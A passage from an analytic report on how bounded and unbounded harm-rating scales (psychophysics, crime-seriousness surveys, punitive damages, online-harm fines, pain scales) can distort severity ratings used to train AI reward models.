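| C, could kill one person | 10,000 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
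| D, mass deaths | 10,000,000 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Both curves leave D far above C, and the square-root curve compresses the mild end instead. Applying the curves here extrapolates well beyond the evidence, since the power law turns the whole range from 40 to 110 decibels into only about a 130-fold range of loudness. But it does show that curvature alone doesn't produce a ceiling effect between C and D. The rater must also have set the top of the scale somewhere below D, which depends partly on which cases the rater has seen.

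### How the rest of the batch changes a rating

Stevens knew that category ratings shift with the spacing of the stimuli and with how often each one appears. Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned such effects into a theory. According to his range-frequency theory, people compromise between two ways of using a scale. They divide the range between the mildest and the most extreme case into equal parts, and they also try to use each category about equally often. In symbols,

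J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

where J is the judgment as a fraction of the whole scale. R, the range value, is the position of the case between the lowest and highest cases in the set, from 0 to 1. F, the frequency value, is its position in the rank order, also from 0 to 1. The weight w is often near one half.

In *The Category Effect with Rating Scales* (1986), Parducci and Douglas Wedell tested how far the frequency part depends on the design of the scale. People rated the sizes of squares in a set of either mostly small or mostly large ones, so the same square ranked higher in the first set than in the second. They rated it larger when it came among mostly small squares. This difference shrank when the scale had more categories and grew when the set contained more different sizes. The results count against short scales for harm, because safety raters judge many different model answers, often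 on scales with only four or five points. Those are the conditions under which ratings should depend most on the other cases in the batch.

This example applies the theory to three batches of 101 answers each, rated from 0 to 4. It weights range and frequency equally, gives identical answers their average rank, and assumes that perceived severity rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in actual severity. That assumption puts A at 0, B at 1, C at 4 and D at 7. The everyday batch has 51 answers like A and 50 like B. The mixed batch has 60 like A, 39 like B, and one each like C and D. The third batch comes from testers who set out to provoke dangerous answers, and has one like A, one like B, 50 like C and 49 like D.

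| Answer | Everyday batch | Mixed batch | Dangerous batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, curt answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| B, wrong tax advice | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| C, could kill one person | – | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| D, mass deaths | – | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Wrong tax advice in the everyday batch gets the same score as a contribution to mass deaths in the dangerous batch. If developers pool the two sets of ratings, they train the reward model to treat those answers as equally bad. This happens even when the everyday raters are careful, because they use the whole scale for the cases in front of them and see no extreme harm that would show them to reserve the top scores.

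Rarity has a separate effect. The gap between C and D is 0.9 points in the mixed batch and 1.8 in the dangerous batch, although both batches cover the same range. Raters tend to use all categories equally often, so when a batch has only one C and one D, which rank next to each other, they rate the two close together at the top of the scale. When most of the batch is dangerous, they spread the dangerous cases over more of the scale. Catastrophic answers are rare in ordinary use, so a batch sampled from ordinary use gives raters little reason to separate them.

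Eisler and Montgomery's practice of presenting the weakest and strongest stimuli first suggests a partial remedy. A developer could show raters an answer like D before they start, which should stop them from giving the top score to tax advice. This would not fix the frequency problem, since every rater of the mixed and dangerous batches has seen both extremes and C's score still moves from 3.1 to 1.7.

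These figures probably overstate how much the rest of the batch would affect ratings in a real project. If a written definition reserves the top category for large-scale casualties, raters can use it to place tax advice whatever else is in the batch, and they already know about disasters they haven't been shown. An AI judge that grades each answer in a fresh conversation doesn't see the rest of the batch, though examples in its prompt might have a similar effect. The calculation applies best to people rating a long queue of answers with vague labels such as "harmful" and "very harmful".

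### Do people judge ratios at all?

Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people may perceive only one relation between two stimuli, and give the same judgment in different numbers depending on whether the experimenter asks for a "ratio" or a "difference". An experimenter who treats the relation as a ratio will then derive a scale that is exponentially related to the one derived by an experimenter who treats it as a difference. If so, the two scales contain the same information, and the bend does not show that a 1-to-7 scale compresses what people hear when they call one sound 64 times as loud as another.

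Suppose a listener hears seven sounds as evenly spaced and rates them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. When asked for magnitudes instead, and shown examples in which each step doubles the number, the same listener answers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. The listener's experience of the sounds was the same both times, and each list can be calculated exactly from the other, so the enormous gaps at the top of the second list are not evidence that the ratings hid anything.

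To test this, experimenters need pairs in which both members vary. For example, the ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference between 4 and 1 is smaller than the difference between 7 and 3. People who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore rank these pairs in one order when asked about ratios and in the opposite order when asked about differences. If they have only one way of comparing, the order will stay the same.

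In *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, Birnbaum (1980) applied this reasoning to nine experiments. They covered the heaviness of lifted weights, the loudness of tones, the darkness of dot patterns and of grey papers, the pitch of tones over a small and a large range, the likeableness of people described by adjectives, and how far east and how far west American cities lie. In most of them, people judged every pairing of seven stimuli under both the ratio and the difference instructions.

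The pairs fell in almost the same order whether people judged "ratios" or "differences". "Ratio" judgments were very nearly a single rising function of "difference" ratings, and the function was roughly exponential, as Torgerson's idea requires. When Birnbaum averaged the logarithms of the "ratios" for each stimulus and plotted them against the average "differences", the points lay close to a straight line. The points should have followed a curve if people had used two operations.

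Birnbaum also tried a correction that favored the rival theory. Psychologists including Fred Attneave had argued that people do not take numbers at face value, so a reported ratio is the perceived ratio raised to some power m. Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis had put m at about 1.47 on average, which means that someone who says "seven times" perceives a ratio of only 3.8. If the rule held for far larger numbers, which nobody has shown, "a thousand times worse" would express a perceived ratio of about 110. Even with this correction, the one-operation theory fitted all nine experiments better. With m set to 3, it still fitted better in all except the one on likeableness. Values above 3 made the two theories almost impossible to tell apart, but separate studies of how people perceive numbers implied an m of only 1.33 to 1.59.

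Birnbaum admitted that defending a null result was awkward, since no experiment can rule out a very small effect of the instructions. But if people used two operations in the way Rule and Curtis's figures imply, the effect should have been large, and it did not appear in any of the nine.

The experiments with cities show that people can produce convincing ratios where none exist. It makes no sense to ask how many times as easterly Philadelphia is as San Francisco, because "east" has no zero point. People answered anyway, and their answers fitted a ratio model well. Birnbaum attributes this to the examples in the instructions, which ran from 12.5 (one eighth) through 100 (equal) to 800 (eight times). A person who judges only distance will give the largest example to the largest distance and the smallest example to the largest distance in the opposite direction. Equal steps of distance then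 produce equal ratios of numbers. On this view, magnitude estimation is a kind of category rating in which each category's number is double the one before.

If that is right, changing the examples should change the numbers people give, and it does. Clairice Veit had people judge the same grey papers with two sets of examples. The largest average "ratio" was 531 when the largest example was 400, and 735 when it was 800. The method has no fixed maximum, but the examples still partly determined how high people's answers went.

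### Stevens's reply and the middle positions

Stevens drew the opposite conclusion from the same disagreement. By Birnbaum's account, he argued in 1971 that people cannot compute differences and that category ratings are biased. He had already written in 1958 that the only proper way to find equal intervals on a continuum of amount is to construct a ratio scale first and derive the intervals from it.

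Stevens's best evidence was how badly people judge intervals. In an experiment he reported in 1957, listeners heard five tones, with the two end tones 40 decibels apart, and adjusted the three between them until the four steps seemed equal. They set the middle tone 5 to 8 decibels higher when they played the tones in rising order than in falling order. The order of listening therefore moved the apparent midpoint by a factor of three to six in energy, so the judgments are certainly biased in some way. But a bias in judging intervals does not establish that people judge ratios correctly.

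Stevens also pointed to experiments that used no numbers. People adjusted two sounds until the ratio between their loudnesses seemed to match the ratio between two brightnesses, and the results agreed with a power law. This answers the complaint that people misuse numbers, but not Torgerson's complaint. If sensation is logarithmic and people match differences, they will choose the same settings, because equal differences between logarithms correspond to equal ratios between stimuli. Stevens himself mentions that another researcher, Garner, tried to have people equate ratios of loudness, and that they seemed unable to distinguish equal ratios from equal intervals.

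Marks thought both scales were valid but measured different things, one the strength of a sensation and the other how dissimilar two sensations are. Someone may give three sounds loudnesses of 1, 2 and 3 but find the second more like the third than like the first. Similarly, a rater could believe that ten thousand deaths are ten times as bad as a thousand and still find the two disasters much more alike than an insult and a murder. An AI developer's choice between those judgments depends on what the numbers are for. Marks also showed that both kinds of scale are unstable. Exponents for loudness varied about twofold between ratio experiments and threefold between interval experiments, and a narrower range of stimuli usually raised them.

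The dispute continued for decades, and Narens (2006) was still examining Torgerson's conjecture and whether subjective intensity supports ratios at all. Birnbaum's evidence is stronger than Stevens's on whether ordinary "ratio" instructions bring out a separate perception of ratios, because only Birnbaum's experiments could have distinguished the two possibilities. It is less clear how far the result applies to harm. Birnbaum suggested that people subtract when ratios are meaningless but might both subtract and divide for something like length. Harm has a natural zero, unlike easterliness, so people might judge its ratios too. But loudness also has a natural zero, silence, and listeners still seemed to subtract when they judged it.

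People seem able to judge ratios of differences. Hagerty and Birnbaum gave 23 students six tasks about how much they would like people described by single adjectives, such as "cruel", "thrifty" or "sincere". When the students compared two people, "ratio" and "difference" instructions again ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. But when they compared the gap between one pair of people with the gap between another, the two instructions gave different orders, each consistent with the operation requested. Hagerty and Birnbaum attributed this to gaps having a true zero, namely no difference. This suggests asking raters how many times larger the step in severity is from harm C to harm D than from harm A to harm B, instead of how many times worse D is than C.

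### Spread and ties

Magnitude estimates may spread more widely than category ratings only because of the response format, so a wider spread does not by itself show that the category scale hid something. When people assign open-ended numbers to crimes or set fines and damages, their answers can span a huge range while category ratings of the same cases span only a few points, and the format could explain that difference. The same is true of the distances between verbal labels on pain scales, where researchers derived those distances from magnitude estimates.

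An exponential curve stretches the distances between ratings, but it cannot separate two cases with the same rating. If raters give C and D the same top score but consistently give D a higher number when the scale has no limit, the bounded scale has lost the order of the two cases, and Torgerson's theory cannot explain this. A good test of whether a harm scale hides severity would therefore check whether the same raters can use another method to reliably order the cases tied in its highest category. This would be much more informative than comparing the overall spread of the two sets of numbers.

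Even if both scales carry the same information, their spacing affects training because training averages scores. Logarithmic scores, like ranks, would make a model that gives lethal dosage advice once in a hundred answers look safer than one that always gives wrong tax advice. Torgerson wrote that if people perceive only one relation, calling it a ratio or a difference is "a decision, not a discovery". Developers' choice of spacing is also partly a decision, about how many small harms should outweigh one large one. When victims can be counted, developers can at least check that decision against the number of people hurt, which can't be learned from a loudness experiment.

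## Judging crimes and online harms with unbounded numbers

Criminologists needed to know how much worse one harm is than another long before AI developers did. The FBI's crime index was a count of seven kinds of offence, so a hundred extra car thefts raised it as much as a hundred extra murders. To weight an index by severity, researchers had to know how many thefts are as bad as one murder, which a ranking doesn't show. They therefore described crimes to people and asked them to rate the seriousness of each with a number that had no upper limit.

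### Surveys of crime severity

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published the founding study, *The Measurement of Delinquency*, in 1964. A 1985 report from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics describes their method. They wrote 141 one-sentence descriptions of offences, which juvenile court judges, police officers and university students rated for seriousness. They then had students rate a shorter list of 21, using both an 11-category scale and magnitude estimation.

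Researchers repeated the exercise in Canada, Puerto Rico, Taiwan and Norway. People in different places mostly put crimes in a similar order but agreed less about how much worse one crime was than another. Tarald Kvalseth found that Norwegian students' numbers correlated at 0.96 with those of Harvard students, but when the Norwegians rated one crime ten times as serious as another, the Harvard students rated it about four times as serious.

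Robert Figlio compared the two formats in 1975, with 216 students and 717 inmates of adult and juvenile institutions in New Jersey. Some rated 20 offences on an 11-point scale, and others chose any numbers they liked. On the 11-point scale, the students and inmates gave the offences similar positions and similar spacing. When they chose their own numbers, the two groups still agreed on the order, but they agreed less about the spacing and hardly at all about the absolute amount of harm. Figlio's students gave numbers about half as large as Sellin and Wolfgang's students had, although the ratios between offences stayed fairly stable.

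In the largest survey of this kind, interviewers questioned 60,000 American adults in 1977. They told each person that stealing a bicycle parked on the street scored 10 for seriousness, and that a crime twice as serious should score 20. Each person rated 25 crimes from a pool of 204. The researchers then rescaled the answers so that the theft of one dollar scored 1.

| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building, 20 people killed | 72.1 |
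| Bomb in a public building, one person killed | 43.9 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes a water supply, 20 people die | 39.1 |
| Bomb in a public building, nobody injured | 24.5 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes a water supply, one person dies | 19.9 |
| Theft of $10,000 from outside a building | 10.9 |
| Theft of $1,000 from outside a building | 6.9 |
| Theft of $10 from outside a building | 1.7 |
| Playing truant from school | 0.2 |

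The worst crime scored 360 times as high as the mildest, whereas averages on a 1-to-5 scale can differ by a factor of five at most. But where an outside measure exists, the scores rise more slowly than that measure. A theft of $10,000 scores only about six times as high as a theft of $10, though it involves a thousand times as much money.

That may be a fair report of how people feel about theft, but adding the scores, as a crime index does, gives strange results. Seven thefts of $10,000 total 76.3, slightly more than a bombing that kills 20 people. Critics of Sellin and Wolfgang questioned from the start whether such scores can be added. The same doubt applies to any training method that averages them, since removing an upper limit does not by itself produce sensible trade-offs between harms.

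### Fines for harmful posts

The study closest to the concern about AI feedback is about social media. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues measured how severe people consider different kinds of harmful post, so that platforms could decide what to remove first. They avoided relying on a Likert-style scale because they thought its upper limit would bias the answers.

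They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, with a little over 200 people in each country. The survey covered 66 types of harm, from clickbait to terrorism. Each person saw a random 33, so each type got about 100 ratings per country. For every type, people imagined seeing a particular post on Facebook, such as one that calls people from a certain country insects, and answered three questions:

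- How much money, if any, would you fine the person who posted it?
- How much money, if any, should Facebook spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content?
- How upsetting is it, from "not at all" to "extremely", in five steps?

People could answer the two money questions with any number from zero up. Some entered enormous numbers, including a fine of 10¹⁷ dollars, so Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5% of values at the 95th percentile. They then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000, because people in different countries used different currencies and had different ideas of a large sum. They measured a harm's severity in each country as the average of its fine and its removal spending.

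In the United States, respondents rated child exploitation imagery the worst harm and "engagement abuse" (clickbait and similar posts) the mildest. On the upset question, the two averaged 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of 1.88. On the money questions, they averaged 258,633 and 17,453, a ratio of almost 15. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the Likert scale had hidden how fast severity grows and would lead platforms to underestimate the worst harms.

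They also sorted the 66 harms in each country from mildest to worst and fitted the curve

y = A × e^(kx)

where y is the severity from the money questions, x is the harm's place in the ranking (1 for the mildest, 66 for the worst), A sets the starting level and k sets the growth. In the US, k was 0.029, so each place in the ranking adds about 3%. R² measures how closely the curve follows the data, with 1 for a perfect fit. The last column, calculated from k, shows how many times higher the curve is at the worst harm than at the mildest.

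| Country | A | k | R² | Worst ÷ mildest on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 40,879 | 0.023 | 0.944 | 4.5 |
| Egypt | 39,838 | 0.024 | 0.909 | 4.8 |
| India | 72,922 | 0.015 | 0.918 | 2.7 |
| Indonesia | 43,874 | 0.025 | 0.894 | 5.1 |
| Philippines | 37,960 | 0.028 | 0.931 | 6.2 |
| Turkey | 26,119 | 0.030 | 0.950 | 7.0 |
| United States | 28,545 | 0.029 | 0.949 | 6.6 |
| Vietnam | 27,099 | 0.031 | 0.914 | 7.5 |

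Average upset ratings, sorted the same way, rose in a much straighter line. The countries agreed most about which harms were the worst and the mildest, and disagreed about many in between. The sexualisation of minors, for example, ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another.

### Problems with the comparison

The ratio of 1.88 means very little because the upset scale has no true zero. Its five answers are evidently numbered from 1 to 5. If we number the same answers from 0 to 4, the two averages become 3.68 and 1.48, and the ratio rises to 2.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratio of two averages cannot exceed 5, so a 15-fold ratio was impossible regardless of how people felt.

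A fairer comparison is how far up each scale the harms fall. On the upset scale, clickbait was 37% of the way from the lowest answer to the highest, and child exploitation imagery was 92% of the way. On the rescaled money scale, they were at 3% and 47%. The money ratio is much larger because people found clickbait moderately upsetting but wanted almost no fine for it, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio.

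However, the same data contain evidence of a ceiling effect. Child exploitation imagery averaged 4.68 among American raters, which is possible only if at least 68% of them chose "extremely upsetting" and so had no way to rate anything else as worse.

The questions also differed in content as well as format. Someone might be only a little more upset by a post that recruits for a terrorist group than by a cruel insult, and still think the recruiter deserves a fine a hundred times larger. Answers to the removal question also depend on how much people think it is worth paying to act quickly. To isolate the effect of the scale, researchers would have to ask the same question in both formats.

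The rescaling causes a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues subtracted each person's smallest answer from all their answers, then stretched the results so that the largest became 550,000. Suppose one person fines the mildest post $900 and the worst $1,000, while another fines them $1 and $1,000,000. After rescaling, both people's answers for these posts are 0 and 550,000. The method preserves the relative sizes of the differences between a person's ratings but doesn't preserve the ratios between the ratings themselves, so Jiang and colleagues are only partly right that it preserved the relative relationships. The 15-fold figure therefore isn't an estimate of how many times worse people think one harm is than another, and there's no simple way to tell whether the original answers would have given a higher or lower figure.

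It also makes the unbounded scale bounded again. Each person's worst harm gets 550,000, whether the 33 types they saw included terrorism or nothing more serious than theft. Ratings then depend on the worst case in the set, much as Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts for category scales.

The exponential fits also don't show that perceived severity grows exponentially. The horizontal axis is each harm's rank, and the step from one rank to the next isn't a fixed amount of harm. If Jiang and colleagues had added 20 more kinds of spam, the flat part of the curve would have been longer and the rise at the end would have looked more abrupt. High R² values are also easy to get from sorted data. If the 66 American averages had risen in a straight line from 17,453 to 258,633, an exponential curve fitted to their logarithms would still have an R² of about 0.9. The published American curve is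 also wrong at both ends, giving about 29,400 for the mildest harm, well above its actual average, and about 194,000 for the worst, well below its own.

The remaining difference is that, for the same set of harms, money answers rose more and more steeply toward the top and upset ratings did not. This resembles the bend that psychologists found between magnitude estimates and category ratings of loudness, and the same doubt applies, because people may make one judgment and express it in differently spaced numbers. Jiang and colleagues released the individual answers, which could support a stronger test. A researcher could take pairs of harms that a person rated "extremely upsetting" and check whether different people's fines put them in the same order. If they did, the five-point scale would have hidden a distinction that people share.

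### Punishment ratings and dollar awards

A study of punitive damages comes closer to a test of one question in two formats. Juries in American civil trials can punish a defendant by ordering them to pay punitive damages on top of compensation, and the amounts had a reputation for being erratic. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) asked whether jurors disagree about how bad the conduct was or only about the money. Exxon, which had an interest in limiting such awards, paid for the study. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave a technical account in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*.

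The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and wrote ten short cases in which a product had injured a customer. They varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the severity of the injury, to produce 28 versions. Each person judged ten cases. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and a second rated how severely to punish it. A third group set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers told everyone to assume that the victim had already received $200,000 in compensation.

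Sunstein and colleagues simulated juries to estimate how consistent their verdicts would be. For each of the 28 cases, they drew 12 people's answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They then repeated the process with new juries and correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that replacing every jury did not change how the cases compared.

| Response | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
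|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Thirty people setting dollar amounts were less consistent than twelve people using a seven-point scale. In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the median simulated award was $2 million, and 95% of the juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. Differences between social groups did not cause the disagreement. When Sunstein and colleagues compared men with women, rich with poor, and white with black and Hispanic people, average punishment ratings for the 28 cases correlated at 0.96 or higher.

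The simulation leaves out discussion, which real juries have. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people gave private judgments and then deliberated in groups of six. Discussion raised dollar awards. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median group award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the group's award matched or exceeded the highest award any member had favoured beforehand. On a punishment scale from 0 to 8, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower.

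The study also confirms that a question's wording can matter as much as its format. When the victim's injury was more serious, outrage ratings did not change but punishment ratings rose slightly, although both used the same scale. The average award rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. Making the company larger almost doubled the awards without affecting either kind of rating, because a payment that would hurt a medium-sized firm may have little effect on a very large one. Dollar answers therefore depend on more than severity, which makes it even harder to attribute the contrast between fines and upset ratings in the Facebook survey to the scale.

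### Scaling without a modulus

Sunstein and colleagues attribute most of the erratic awards to the lack of a modulus, or shared reference case. Without one, people choose their own. One person might call a noise 10 and another might call it 200. If the first person then gives a louder noise 25, the second will probably give it 500. They agree that the louder noise is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

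A simple model separates the agreement from the disagreement. Suppose that juror j's award for case i is

award = mⱼ × sᵢ × e

where mⱼ is the juror's personal modulus, sᵢ is the severity on which jurors agree, and e is random variation. In the following example, three jurors have no random variation and agree perfectly that the serious case is 4 times as bad as the mild one and the grave case 20 times as bad.

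| | Mild case | Serious case | Grave case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror P | $10,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Juror Q | $100,000 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Juror R | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

R fines the mild case five times as much as P fines the grave one. If different jurors hear different cases, as happens in court and in the simulation, an award may depend more on who the jurors were than on what the company did. Averaging the awards doesn't solve the problem, because R's numbers make up 90% of the total. If R held an eccentric view of one case, the average would mostly reflect that view rather than those of the other two jurors.

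Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(award) = log mⱼ + log sᵢ + log e

R's modulus is 100 times P's, but in base-10 logarithms R's answers are 2 higher than P's in every case. The three jurors now have equal influence on how far apart the cases are. Logarithms also bring enormous answers closer to the rest. Replacing each juror's awards with the ranks 1, 2 and 3 removes the modulus altogether.

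Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, measured how much these changes help by calculating what share of the variation in people's answers came from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between people or random noise.

| Response | Original answers | After ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 49% | 58% |
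| Dollars | 6% | 51% |

Taking logarithms of the dollar awards raised their share from 6% to 42%. People therefore shared a sense of which cases were worse, and most of the apparent chaos came from disagreement about how to convert severity into dollars.

Logarithms preserve severity better than ranking because they keep the ratios between cases. Ranking removes the noise by discarding the distances between cases, which were the reason for using unbounded numbers. Dividing each person's answers by their own answer to a shared reference case also keeps the ratios. In the example, dividing by the mild case gives 1, 4 and 20 for all three jurors. Court juries can't do this because they see only one case, but a safety rater who judges hundreds of AI answers could.

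Supplying a modulus at the start should have a similar effect, and the national crime survey used the bicycle theft as its modulus. But the reference case has to be reasonably close to the cases people are judging. Sunstein and colleagues point out that jurors who knew only that $0 means acceptable conduct and $200 means a reckless act with minimal harm would still not know how much to award in most punitive damages cases. A stolen bicycle may likewise be little help in rating a massacre. A modulus also doesn't correct for people who stretch their numbers more than others, as the Norwegian students did, because stretching changes the ratios between ratings.

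Even after ranking, the dollar awards distinguished the cases slightly less well than the punishment ratings did. This counts against the idea that unbounded numbers always carry more information, but the experiment barely tested the top of the scale. Every case concerned an injury to one customer, and the highest average punishment rating was 5.14 out of 6, so a seven-point scale had enough room for them. The study shows that unbounded numbers are noisy and how to reduce the noise, but it doesn't show what would happen if the cases ranged from a minor burn to a mass poisoning.

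### When the number of victims barely counts

People may fail to register how large a harm is before they choose any number. Economists use the term scope insensitivity when people's judgments of a problem hardly change with its size. The standard example, which Kahneman and colleagues take from a 1992 study by Desvousges and others, concerns migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year, and said how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The question set no upper limit on the amount, so a bounded scale does not explain why the answers were so similar.

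Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to "valuation by prototype". People picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and their answer expresses their feelings about that image, which are the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds drown. They cite other studies with similar results. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. When researchers varied the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to reduce it varied by a factor of four.

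The same thing seems to have happened in the national crime survey, which used unbounded numbers for human deaths. A bomb that kills 20 people scored 1.6 times as high as one that kills one person, and for deadly pollution the ratio was about two. The first death added 19.4 points to the score of a bomb that injures nobody, while the next 19 added 28.2 in total, or about 1.5 each. A bomb that slightly injures 20 people scored lower than one that slightly injures one person, 30.5 against 33.0. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests this may be because nobody saw all 204 crimes, so people who rated one version may not have seen the other.

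This report's example assumes that the answer that contributes to mass deaths (D) is a thousand times worse than the dosage advice that could kill one person (C). If scores kept growing with the number of deaths at the rate they did between one and 20 deaths, a thousand deaths would score about three times as high as one death for bombs, and about five times as high for pollution. This extrapolates far beyond 20 deaths, and nobody has tested it. But if it is even roughly right, most of the difference between C and D would disappear even on a scale with no upper limit.

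The crime figures may have increased only modestly because people were judging guilt, not because they failed to consider the number of deaths. They may have thought that someone who plants a bomb in a public building has done much the same thing whether one person is inside or 20. The bird results are harder to explain this way, since nobody in that story intends any harm. Defenders of such surveys blame poor technique, or argue that people have only so much to spend on good causes. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small for people's budgets to matter much, and that similar neglect appears in tasks that don't involve money. For example, people who look back on a painful medical procedure give little weight to how long it lasted.

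People do take size into account when they judge several problems of different sizes. In unpublished experiments by Kahneman and Ritov, people read about different animal species whose populations had fallen by different percentages, and either rated the importance of each problem or decided how much of a $40 donation to spend on it. Both answers rose with the size of the decline. But a larger decline added about the same amount for a well-loved species as for an unpopular one, although one would expect it to add more for animals that people care about more. People seemed to add size as one more bad feature instead of multiplying their concern for the species by it.

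Comparison also affects which kinds of harm seem worse. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 114 people set punitive damages for a business fraud, a case in which a faulty safety cap led to a child's serious injury, or both. Those who saw only one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among those who saw both, 75% punished the injury more heavily, and the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. People who see a fraud by itself apparently compare it with other frauds. A safety rater who judges one answer at a time could likewise give bad tax advice a high number because it is bad compared with other tax advice.

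## The dispute over clinical pain scales

Hospital patients who are asked to rate their pain from 0 to 10 also choose a number by comparison. They compare what they feel with the worst pain they can imagine, which differs from person to person. Clinicians and philosophers have long disagreed about what the numbers mean, and much of the disagreement is about the top of the scale.

### The two standard scales

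The numerical rating scale, as *Psychometric Properties of the Pain Numeric Rating Scale* describes it, is usually a line with 11 marks, from 0 for "no pain" to 10 for "the worst possible pain". The visual analogue scale is a plain line 10 centimetres long, with similar words at its ends. The patient puts a cross on the line, and someone measures its distance from the "no pain" end in millimetres, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Some patients have described this as "almost guesswork", according to Kersten, White and Tennant (2014), in *Is the Pain Visual Analogue Scale Linear and Responsive to Change?*

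*Metric Anatomy of Pain*, a 2026 review of pain assessment tools, rates the overall quality of both scales as high by the usual standards. These include whether repeated scores agree and whether scores respond to changes in pain. A scale could meet these standards even if the step from 9 to 10 covered far more pain than the step from 1 to 2.

### What counts as the worst pain imaginable

The meaning of a 10 on a pain scale depends on the pain a person has experienced. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, which reports on the work of the taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk, gives the example of childbirth. A woman who has given birth may imagine a more intense pain at the top of the scale than a man does, so her 4 probably means more pain than his. If the worst pain she can imagine is twice as intense as the worst he can imagine, and both divide the scale evenly,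 her 4 and his 8 describe equally intense pain.

Cluster headache, which causes attacks of severe pain on one side of the head, usually around the eye, is an example of a condition that reaches the top of the scale. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) reports an internet survey in which 1,604 people with the condition rated an attack, and other painful conditions they had experienced, from 0 to 10.

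| Condition | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| Labour | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Pancreatitis | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Of these respondents, 1,157 (72%) rated an attack at 10, so they could not give a higher number if their attacks got worse. They had more attacks a day than people who gave lower scores (4.0 against 3.5) and were more likely to have swollen eyelids (77% against 66%), which suggests that a 10 means something different from a lower score. But the ratings cannot show whether some of the 1,157 had worse pain than others.

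Because the same people rated several conditions, the survey avoids some of the problems of comparing one person's 7 with another's. But having had cluster headaches may have led them to rate the other conditions lower. A woman who has had both may rate labour 7 to leave room for the headache, while a woman who has only given birth might rate it 10. *Cluster Headache in Kuwait* reports scores from 7 to 10 on a visual analogue scale, with a median of 8.5, for 46 hospital patients. The two studies used different scales and found patients in different ways, so the lower scores may not mean that the Kuwaiti patients were in less pain.

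### Evidence for and against equal steps

Some researchers have tested whether the scale is linear, meaning that equal steps on it stand for equal changes in pain. Patients mark their pain on a line, receive painkillers, and mark it again once they feel half as much pain. On a linear scale that starts at zero, the second mark should be half as far along. Myles and Urquhart (2005), in *The Linearity of the Visual Analogue Scale*, did this with 22 patients in severe acute pain, following an earlier study of milder pain after surgery. *Acute Pain Management*, a guide to the evidence, cites the two studies as showing that the scale is linear for mild to moderate pain and for severe pain.

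The test has a weakness, because a patient who has marked 80 and then hears the word "half" can work out that the second mark belongs near 40. The two answers would then agree whether or not either is proportional to pain.

*The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983) used controlled heat. Chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers rated five-second applications to the forearm at six temperatures from 43 to 51 °C. Their ratings followed power functions of temperature, and these functions predicted people's separate estimates of how many times stronger one sensation was than another. The exponent was 2.1 for how intense the heat felt and 3.8 for how unpleasant it was, so unpleasantness rose faster with temperature. This is better evidence than the halving test, but it covers only brief pain that volunteers were willing to accept.

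*The Numeric Rating Scale for Clinical Pain Measurement* (Hartrick, Kovan and Shapiro, 2003) found a linear relation between the numerical and visual analogue pain scales in some groups, including women in labour. This doesn't establish that either scale is linear in pain, because patients could compress both scales in the same way.

The main evidence against linearity comes from Kersten and colleagues, who studied 221 people waiting for a hip or knee replacement. The patients marked a visual analogue scale every day for a week. The researchers then used Rasch analysis, a method that infers the distance between marks from how consistently they separate people with different amounts of pain. In this model, the probability that a patient chooses mark k, if the choice is between k and the mark just below it, is

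1 / (1 + e^(bₖ − θ))

where θ is the patient's pain and bₖ is the amount of pain at which the two marks are equally likely. The next table gives their conversion for one day's ratings, with both columns rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Mark on the line | Estimated position on an equal-interval scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 20 | 35 |
| 40 | 45 |
| 60 | 53 |
| 80 | 64 |
| 90 | 72 |
| 98 | 89 |
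| 100 | 100 |

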